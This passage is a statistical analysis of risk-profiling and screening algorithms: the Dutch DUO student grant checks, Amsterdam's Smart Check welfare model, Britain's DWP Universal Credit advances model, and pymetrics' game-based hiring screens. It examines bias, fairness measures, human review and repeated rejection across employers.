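In 2014 and 2017, DUO and the central government's audit service drew random samples of students to estimate how common misuse was. They found misuse in 14 of 387 cases (3.6%) in 2014 and 11 of 293 (3.8%) in 2017. Among students selected through the normal process, DUO established misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. In 2014, the normal process found misuse about eleven times as often as random selection.

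The later pair of figures is a rougher comparison because it spans two years and the populations differed somewhat. A 2015 reform had ended the grant for new students outside vocational education. In addition, some checks had no clear result, including 375 of the 3,179 in 2014, for example because the student was not at home or refused to let the investigator in. Without those 375 cases, the rate of misuse in 2014 would be 44%.

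Algorithm Audit concluded from these figures that risk profiling had been effective, but the figures reflect the whole process, including the exemptions, the instructions and the staff's judgement. The random samples alone provide a better test of the formula, because every student in them also had a risk category. In the 2014 sample, 7 of the 49 students in the top two categories had misused the grant (14.3%), compared with 7 of the 338 others (2.1%). Random visits to students in the top two categories would therefore have found misuse about four times as often as random visits to students in the whole pool. The further rise from 14% to 39% came from how staff chose students within and outside those categories, including any attention they paid to the exact score. With only seven cases, the true rate in the top categories could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%.

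In the 2017 sample, which covered only vocational students, misuse was less common in the top two categories (2 of 111 cases) than in the rest (9 of 182). The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the categories worked for these students. Yet in 2019, when DUO visited almost only vocational students, it established misuse in more than a third of its checks. Staff may have been good at spotting clues that the formula ignored, such as too many people registered in a small flat. Investigators who expected to find misuse may also have judged the same evidence more harshly than they would have in a random check. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased.

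The individual criteria did no better. The formula gave more points to younger students, but none of the 24 students aged 15 to 18 in the 2014 sample had misused the grant. Distance from the parents' home was the most useful of the three criteria. In 2014, misuse was clearly more common among students who lived up to 1 km or between 2 and 5 km from their parents, and none of the 137 who lived more than 50 km away had misused the grant. But in the 2017 sample, none of the 52 students living within 2 km had misused it either.

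### Comparing scores with visits

Algorithm Audit tried to separate the staff's influence from the formula's by comparing how each treated distance. In 2014, students who lived at a different address in their parents' postcode area had an average score of 104, which was 3.7 times the average of 28.2 for all students. Their chance of selection for a visit was 10.8%, or 8.3 times the average of 1.3%. The two ratios were 3.0 and 6.8 for students living up to a kilometre from their parents, and 2.7 and 3.5 for those one to two kilometres away. Algorithm Audit took the gap between the ratios as evidence of a strong overreaction by staff, and thought the written instructions were the likely reason.

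These ratios are not strictly comparable, because the chance of a visit is a proportion of students and the score is points on a scale that DUO invented. A student with 100 points isn't necessarily twice as likely to be misusing the grant as one with 50. If DUO had given everybody 50 extra points, the order of the list would have stayed the same, but the ratio of 3.7 would have fallen to 2.0. The average of 28.2 also includes about 34,000 students with a score of zero. Leaving them out would lower the ratio to 3.2, again without changing the order of the other students.

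Staff who followed the formula exactly would not have produced a visit ratio of 3.7 either. Suppose an office can visit ten of 1,000 students, of whom 20 score 100 points and the rest score 30. The 20 students score about 3.2 times the average. If staff strictly follow the ranking, all ten visits go to these 20, who then have a 50% chance of a visit, or 50 times the average. Because the office can make so few visits, a moderate difference in scores becomes a very large difference in visits.

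DUO's staff may therefore have visited fewer students who lived in their parents' postcode area than they would have by following the formula's order. One could check this by taking the regional lists from 2014, removing the exempt students, filling each region's quota strictly by score and comparing the result with the actual visits. This would isolate the staff's influence, and DUO's records contain most of the data needed. The instructions do make some double counting likely. Eva's score is already high because she lives near her parents, so a staff member who then picks her for that reason uses the same fact twice. Algorithm Audit advised DUO not to use a criterion in more than one step.

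### Students with a non-European background

DUO did not record where students' families came from, so the first report could not measure differences by origin. Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals for groups of students, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses them. It counts a student as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

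The addendum's two best-known ratios compare students with a non-European background to students of Dutch origin, among everyone who received the grant on 1 February 2014. Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be in the top two risk categories and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. Staff selected about 3.2% of them and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

The addendum lists the ratio of 6.2 under manual selection, but that figure also includes the formula's effect, because staff started from a list the formula had already ordered. Comparing students in the same risk group gives a closer measure of the staff's part. Within the top two risk categories, students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. Among students with a low risk label, they were 1.8 times as likely.

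The share of students with a non-European background at each stage gives a similar picture.

| Group | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All students with the grant | 22.0% | about 39% |
| Top two risk categories | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |

The addendum gives 2,810 checks for 2014 rather than 3,179, and 740 for 2019 rather than 934. It probably leaves out checks without a clear result, which would account for almost exactly the difference in both years.

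The formula raised the share in 2014 because two of its criteria were *proxies*, neutral facts that correlate with a sensitive one. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students with this background also lived closer to their parents on average. The age criterion slightly favoured them because they tended to be older.

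Some of the further rise to 63.2% may still be due to the formula, since the two categories cover a wide range of scores. In the "very high" category alone, 43.5% of students had a non-European background. Students in the lowest vocational levels who lived up to a kilometre from their parents had some of the highest scores, and 57.5% of them had a non-European background. That is still below the 63.2% among students selected for a check, so it seems unlikely that staff were only following the order of the list.

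The evidence from 2019 is stronger. That year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be in the top two categories, partly because DUO often had no address for their parents and gave those students a score of zero. Students with a non-European background were still 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a check. Nearly all of the imbalance therefore appeared after the formula sorted students into categories.

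Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the imbalance arose at this stage. Staff could see students' names, which may have influenced them without their noticing. The rules alone could also have caused the imbalance. For example, if students of Dutch origin more often live in student houses, exempting those houses would shift visits towards other students. An instruction to look closely at students living with relatives would have a similar effect if that arrangement is more common in migrant families.

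Holstege and colleagues tested a program that might have helped DUO notice the problem without data on origin. It repeatedly divides students into groups to find groups that the formula treats differently. In the 2014 data it found three, in which the formula had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. The researchers then used the national statistics to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these groups, respectively, had a non-European background. The program's groupings might have prompted DUO to ask who these students were. But the program sorted students by the same three criteria as the formula and examined only the formula's labels, so it would have missed any disparity that staff added.

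### Misuse among students nobody visited

When DUO checked a student, it usually learned whether the grant was justified, but it had no such information about the other 245,470 students in 2014. The 38.9% success rate among visited students therefore does not show whether there was almost no misuse among the rest or a great deal.

Only the random sample can be used to estimate how much misuse the process missed. If 3.6% of all 248,649 students were misusing the grant, there were about 9,000 cases, and the process found 1,238 of them, or roughly one in seven. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from one in four to one in twelve. The great majority of students who misused the grant were therefore excluded cases, whom DUO never visited, mainly because the process covered only 1.3% of students. It was still much better than chance at choosing whom to visit.

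Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups have 10,000 students each, and 4% of each group misuse the grant. An agency visits 1,000 students from the first group and 100 from the second, choosing at random within each. It will find about 40 cases in the first and four in the second. Anyone who looks only at the proven cases will conclude that the first group is ten times as dishonest, and may send even more investigators there next year. In DUO's records, proven misuse was more common among young vocational students who lived near their parents, as the formula predicted. Algorithm Audit pointed out that both the formula and the staff had influenced who was in those records.

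For the same reason, nobody knows whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often than others. The addendum reports that they were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse. If this ratio has the same basis as the ratio of 6.2 for all checks, then visits to them found misuse more often than visits to students of Dutch origin. That could reflect a real difference in behaviour. But staff may also have had stronger clues in the cases they picked from this group, or investigators may have been more inclined to disbelieve these students.

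A large enough random sample could show whether students with a non-European background misuse the grant more often than other students. The 2014 sample would have included about 85 students from this group and, at the average rate, three cases of misuse among them. To distinguish reliably between a rate of 6% in this group and 3% among everyone else, DUO would have needed a sample of about 2,600 students, which is most of a year's visits. Those visits would have found far less misuse than its normal ones, so an agency that judges its inspectors by the number of cases they find has little reason to make them.

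Only students whom DUO had ruled against could object. Depending on the year, between 79% and 85% of those who did had a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so the process did not correct the imbalance in who had to object.

### Apology and compensation

On 1 March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had disadvantaged one group without sufficient justification. He relied on a separate study by the consultancy PwC. After the figures on origin came out, he wrote to parliament that the distortion seemed even stronger than that study had suggested (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). The government also conceded, in answers to members of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), that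 type of education had not been a justified criterion because its statistical link with misuse was too weak.

Dutch courts had accepted risk profiles in principle. In cases about welfare recipients with undeclared assets abroad, the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, allowed officials to select people by a combination of non-Dutch origin, age and holiday habits. Algorithm Audit notes that the tribunal required very weighty reasons for a profile aimed at people from one country of birth. DUO's formula did not use origin, and for years this seemed to be enough. When DUO reviewed the formula after an earlier childcare benefits scandal, it checked only for direct discrimination and found none. The government has since announced a 61 million euro compensation plan, according to Holstege and colleagues.

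## Welfare reviews in Amsterdam and Britain

When Amsterdam began designing an algorithm in 2019 to pick welfare applications for investigation, its caseworkers were already picking them by hand, so the city could test whether the algorithm selected better than they did. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments. The DWP tested whether the model selected better than chance by comparing it with a partly random sample of requests.

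### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send a suspicious one to the city's investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home without warning. The applicant may have to wait longer for money. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In those cases, Bodaar said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

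Amsterdam wanted its algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to flag fewer applicants and to flag them more accurately. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that let staff see which facts had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were labelled "investigation-worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of code and data that the city released.

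The label "investigation-worthy" means that an application resembles those that city staff had found to merit a closer look, not that it is fraudulent. The city admitted that this judgement was partly a matter of opinion. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people whom someone had already decided to investigate. More than half of these cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such a group will tend to overestimate the risk in ordinary applications, and a cut-off of 0.56 will then flag too many of them.

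After Smart Check flagged an application, three more people handled it, according to the city's register entry, City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*. One enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. Income staff also handled the unflagged applications and could still send one to the investigators. Because a person dealt with every application, Smart Check excluded none in the strict sense, but it did determine which applicants were examined more closely by default.

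### Correcting the first model

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. How biased the original model appears depends heavily on the measure used.

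| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Both can be true because the share of applications worth investigating differed between the groups in this data. The figures imply shares of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When the shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

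To correct the imbalance, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 investigation-worthy non-Western applicants counts as five sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, investigation-worthy cases make up half of the group's weighted total. The same happens in the Western group if each of the 40 investigation-worthy applicants counts as one and a quarter and each of the other 60 as five sixths. The model is then less likely to treat a fact that is common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign.

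In tests, reweighting nearly equalised the share of wrongly flagged people in the two groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap, a side effect the city had not looked for.

The city ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first model's pattern. The reweighted model seemed fairer than the caseworkers and about 20% more accurate in internal tests.

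### The 2023 pilot

Between spring and late summer 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. At their usual rate of about 7%, caseworkers would have flagged roughly 110 of them. The model flagged more people than the old process, although the city had wanted fewer, and the share of flags that proved justified hardly changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

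Smart Check's accuracy was a little better than it sounds. Flagging more people usually means accepting weaker cases, which lowers the share of correct flags. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but roughly the same share of its flags were correct. With a higher cut-off, it might have beaten the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports also thought a higher cut-off would easily fix the excess of flags. The change in the direction of the bias was harder to explain.

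Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 240 people, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With fewer wrong flags, a gap of that size would be even more likely to arise by chance. The pilot was therefore too small to show whether the model was biased against women.

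Accounts differ on whether the pilot directly compared the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry may reconcile these accounts, since staff handled every application but may not have recorded which ones they would have flagged without the model. If so, the caseworker figures come from an earlier period, and changes in who applied could explain some of the difference between caseworkers and the model.

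In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. De Koning's team wanted about another year of testing, but Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on outside consultants. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

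Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased procedure. In the pilot the model wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals, and the city's test had found the same two patterns among caseworkers. The model failed the standard of equal treatment, but compared with the caseworkers it replaced, it may have changed little except the number of investigations.

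A trial that replaces one filter with another therefore does not show the effect of introducing a filter where there was none. Replacing caseworkers who flag 7% of applications with a model that also flags 7% changes only which people get investigated. If nobody had screened applications before, every flag would have meant an additional investigation, and any bias would have been entirely new. Compared with the city's practice before 2007, when it visited every applicant's home, either filter reduces investigations by sparing most people that visit.

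### Advance payments in Britain

Britain also used to check everyone. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The advance is a loan of up to the amount of that payment. DWP once required claimants to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before it paid an advance. After it opened online applications, auditors counted a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

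As part of its response, the department tested a machine-learning model in 2021–22, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports that the department has used the model on live requests for advances since May 2022. The model estimates from past cases how likely a request is to be fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an employee before any money is paid. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. A person who is turned down can appeal or ask again, and their main Universal Credit claim continues separately.

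According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, the employee reviewing a request sees no risk score and does not know that the model selected it. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low-risk. These unusual precautions remove most of the suggestion of risk that a flag normally carries. Amsterdam instead showed staff the reasons for a label and relied on training and written instructions to stop them from trusting it too much.

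### Three times better than chance

DWP reports that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a control sample. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes that sample confusingly, as random high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, so the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP must have drawn the same fraction of each type, or weighted the results to represent all requests. Either way, the figure compares a flagged request with an average one. It is somewhat lower than the roughly fourfold difference for the top risk categories in the Dutch student grant checks.

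How often the flags are right depends on the share of average requests that staff would decline, as well as on the ratio. If staff would decline 2% of average requests, they decline about 6% of flagged ones, and the other 94% of flags are false alarms. If they would decline 20% of average requests, they decline 58% of flagged ones. DWP does not disclose how widely it uses the model, saying the information could help fraudsters. It also counts a flag as correct whenever an employee declines the request, so wrongly turning down an honest claimant who was flagged raises the model's success rate.

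DWP told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, so staff reject about one in 430 of the requests it scores. Compared with using the department's other fraud controls alone, the model changes the outcome of at most about 0.2% of requests, and fewer if those controls would have caught some of the same ones.

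The amount of fraud the model misses is much less certain. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. If the true loss was £30 million, the model stopped about one in every nineteen pounds that would otherwise have been paid wrongly. DWP argues that its wider improvements prevented far more fraud than the model did directly, which is plausible but is little evidence of the model's own value. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's colleagues that the small saving raises questions about whether the model is proportionate. DWP did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

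### Who gets referred

Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's July 2025 assessment gives fuller figures for 2024–25. The table shows how likely the model was to refer a request from each group, and how likely staff were to decline a referred request, relative to a comparison group.

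| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that the referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

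DWP considers it reasonable for a group to be referred more often if it also has more correct referrals. It therefore accepted the results for young people, who had more of both. It conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for people over 45, who were referred more often but less accurately. It also promised to act on the result for non-UK nationals.

The standard is too lenient in one case. DWP called the result for couples good because the model referred them less often and staff declined a smaller share of their referred requests. But the difference in decline rates is so large that couples may have had more false alarms per request than single people, counting a false alarm as a referred request that staff did not decline. If staff decline 30% of referred requests from single people, they decline about 7% of those from couples. Of every 1,000 referrals of single people,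 700 are then false alarms. The same number of requests from couples leads to 830 referrals, of which about 770 are false alarms. Couples have more false alarms per request whenever staff decline more than about a fifth of the referrals of single people.

The British system would also look worse on nationality under Amsterdam's measure. Staff declined referred requests at about the same rate for both groups, so a non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely as a UK national to be referred and then cleared. Amsterdam's first model was only about 1.3 times as likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones, and the city refused to use it without correction.

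IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, inspected confidential information on a visit to DWP and reported that nationality is not one of the model's inputs. The difference must therefore come from other facts about the claims. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may only appear to come from a particular group. The department could not test for differences by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered the optional questions. Amnesty International warned the committee that such systems may be "untestable for discrimination".

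These results describe the model before the retraining that DWP promised. In July 2026, DWP sent the committee a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published on 3 September.

### What the human reviewer can correct

The department's main defence is that staff make every decision. A spokesperson told Trendall's colleagues that "real people always make the final call". This gives considerable protection against a wrongful refusal, because the employee has the file, knows nothing about the score and can approve the advance.

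An employee who clears a flagged claimant cannot undo the delay caused by the referral, though. Half of the people whom the model flagged and staff then cleared waited at least a day for their money, whereas people whose requests no fraud control had stopped typically got it the same day. Other fraud checks cause the same median delay. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and even a short delay can matter because people ask for an advance when they need money before their first payment. Some also had to find more documents. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a summary from the NAO, Britain's public spending auditor, reports that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to face such demands because the model referred them too often.

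If the model does not refer a request, DWP pays it without an employee examining it, unless it falls in the random low-risk sample or another control catches it. An employee who sees one file at a time would also struggle to notice that the model refers one nationality more than twice as often as another, because that pattern is visible only in the totals.

Human review can even make it harder to get those totals. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The answer depends on the word "directly", because the advances model refers requests to an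 employee for review, which DWP does not count as a fraud investigation.

### Choosing existing claims for review

DWP is now trying a similar approach on people who already receive Universal Credit. Its Targeted Case Reviews, which began in 2022, check whether existing claims are correct. The government has extended them to 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025), and about 6,000 people work on them. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to help choose which claims to review. DWP again said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

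Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find that DWP is paying someone too little as well as too much. An underpaid claimant whom the model does not select may therefore lose money, whereas an honest person who requests an advance is always better off without a referral. A model trained only to find overpayments would do nothing for underpaid claimants, however carefully staff handled the files it selected.

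DWP was already choosing claims for review before this test, so the relevant comparison is between the model and its existing method, as it was in Amsterdam. The department could give reviewers a mixture of claims chosen by the model, by the existing method and at random, without telling them how each was chosen. It already hides the source of a referral from the staff who check advances. Recording how long each review took and which documents the claimant had to supply would also show the burden on people whose claims turned out to be correct.

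## Game-based screening of four million job applications

Employers often buy applicant screening from a vendor, which may be screening many of the same people for other companies. One vendor, pymetrics, assessed applicants by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

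The study compares applicants of different races for the same position, compares repeated rejections with what chance would produce, and compares pymetrics models with one another. It can't compare pymetrics with human recruiters, or with hiring without a filter, because the records contain the models' recommendations but not the employers' decisions.

### From games to a recommendation

Employers sent applicants to pymetrics to play 12 or 16 short games. One game, in which they popped balloons, was meant to measure their tolerance for risk. Others measured traits such as processing speed, trust and altruism.

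For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups. The positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues that pymetrics paid for, describes the employees as high performers whom the client helped identify. The model therefore learned how these employees played the games differently from other people. It had no examples of applicants who were hired and then did badly.

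The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the study's data, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a score below it as "do not recommend". The employer received the result and decided whom to interview. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

In the benefit checks, the number of staff largely determined how many people the office selected. The pymetrics cut-off was a fixed point on a scale, so a model could recommend 1,400 people for a single vacancy.

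### 1,005 people and 0.78 bits

An average position drew 2,404 applications. The model did not recommend 41.8% of them, so recruiters probably never saw about 1,005 of the applicants. But if the employer hired one person, the whole process narrowed the pool by log₂(2,404) ≈ 11.2 bits. The model contributed only log₂(1/0.582) ≈ 0.78 bits, a selection share of about 7%.

The first figure counts the people who lost their chance of human consideration. The second measures how much of the choice the model made, and it is small because about 1,399 people remained after the screening. If the employer hired 50 people for the position, the total narrowing would be only 5.6 bits and the model's share would double to 14%, but the model would still have excluded the same 1,005 people.

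The other 93% of the narrowing may not have involved a person either. Reading 1,399 applications at two minutes each would take about 47 hours. Wilson and colleagues say that clients could apply further filters, such as a CV screen, and any software that did so would add to the number of excluded cases.

Neither figure shows whether the model changed who got the job. If the employer's preferences were unrelated to the model's scores, the model would fail to recommend the employer's favourite among all 2,404 applicants 42% of the time. If preferences and scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, this would happen only 1% to 2% of the time. At the same correlation, the shortlist of ten from 1,000 discussed earlier missed the manager's favourite about 80% of the time. A filter that keeps more than half of the pool can be fairly inaccurate and still rarely exclude the employer's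 first choice.

### Racial disparities by position

American regulators compare how often a hiring procedure selects people from different groups. Under the "four-fifths rule", a procedure has an adverse impact on a group if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. If a model recommends 90 of 200 Black applicants and 120 of 200 white applicants, the rates are 45% and 60%, so the ratio is 0.75. The test statistic is 3.0, above the 1.96 required for significance. With 40 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a statistic of only 1.3, and the difference would not count as adverse impact.

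Across all positions, pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule. Its models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, was 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues argue that combining positions is the wrong test, because the rule exists to detect discrimination by a single employer. If one model recommends 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse work, and another recommends 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for jobs in finance, the combined rates can be identical even though both positions fail the rule.

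The researchers therefore tested each position that had enough applicants who reported their race. After correcting for the hundreds of tests they ran, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.6%), on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%), on Hispanic applicants in six positions, and on white applicants in four. Without the correction, the numbers for Black and Asian applicants were 136 and 75.

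The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. These percentages include people whom the models did recommend, so they don't measure how many applicants the disparity affected. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated how many more applications the models would have recommended if they had selected every group in these positions at the rate of the most-selected group. The increase would have been 11,513 applications from Black applicants, or 7.5% of all their applications, and 29,320 from Asian applicants, or 3.8%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes this as 40,000 more applications advancing to the next stage, but it is unknown how many would have led to jobs.

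The count misses some real disparities in small positions, where gaps rarely reach statistical significance. Chance widened some of the gaps that do reach significance, which inflates the estimated shortfall. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and those who did may not be typical. The data are global, with London the most common city, so some of the positions may fall outside American law.

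The results are surprising because pymetrics tested its models for this problem before using them. Wilson and colleagues inspected the code in 2020 and found that it correctly applied the four-fifths rule. They could not get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the training data. But the tests used a sample of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who apply for one bank's graduate jobs may differ from that sample, so a model that passed the tests could still treat racial groups unequally among those applicants. The audit did not cover the company's later checks on real applicants.

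Bommasani and colleagues could not establish the cause. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also said that the models learn from each firm's existing staff, who may not be very diverse.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, still has an auditor check the system every year. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises the July 2025 audit, in which the models recommended 59.0% of Black applicants and 57.1% of white ones. This reverses the earlier order, perhaps because the models have improved or the mix of positions has changed. The audit again combined all positions, so it can't rule out disparities like those in the earlier data.

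### When several employers use one vendor

Suppose that the same 1,000 people apply to four employers, and each employer's filter rejects 400 of them. About 26 people will fail all four if the filters are unrelated, but 400 will if the employers share a model. Each employer's records look the same in both cases, with an excluded share of 40% and a narrowing of 0.74 bits. Only someone who can follow individual applicants across employers can see the difference.

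Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled this situation with firms that take turns to hire. Each firm chooses between a common vendor's ranking and its own, which is private but less accurate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share only some components, and predicted that these too would tend to reject the same people.

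The pymetrics data allowed a test for this pattern among real applicants. Most people (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position, but about 534,000 applied to more. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The table compares these results with two extremes, assuming for simplicity that every position turns down 41.8% of its applicants.

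| Positions applied to | No recommendation, if decisions are unrelated | No recommendation, observed | No recommendation, if all positions share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% | 42% |

Repeated rejection was thus far more common than with unrelated decisions, and far less common than with one model for everybody. Bommasani and colleagues calculated more carefully how much repeated rejection unrelated decisions would produce, using the actual rate for each position, and found more than that at every number of applications. The result for ten positions comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. The result for four positions is much firmer because it comes from 35,712 people.

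Part of the link between employers comes directly from shared models. At least 42 models served more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score both times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, describes this as happening whenever two companies use pymetrics, but few applicants were scored by the same model twice.

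More often, different models were applied to the same game results. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could have those results count in every application during that time. The models were also similar to one another if successful employees at different firms tended to play alike. Using the same results across employers could in principle help applicants too, since pymetrics advertised a service that redirected rejected candidates to better-fitting roles at its other clients.

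It is harder to say how much of the repeated rejection is due to employers sharing a vendor. Even independent recruiters would reject the same people more often than chance if they judged suitability with any accuracy, because some applicants are better suited to a given kind of work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Some of the repeated rejection may also arise because people who get a job stop applying, while those who keep being rejected carry on.

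As a check, the researchers reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what would be expected if employers made their decisions independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single provider.

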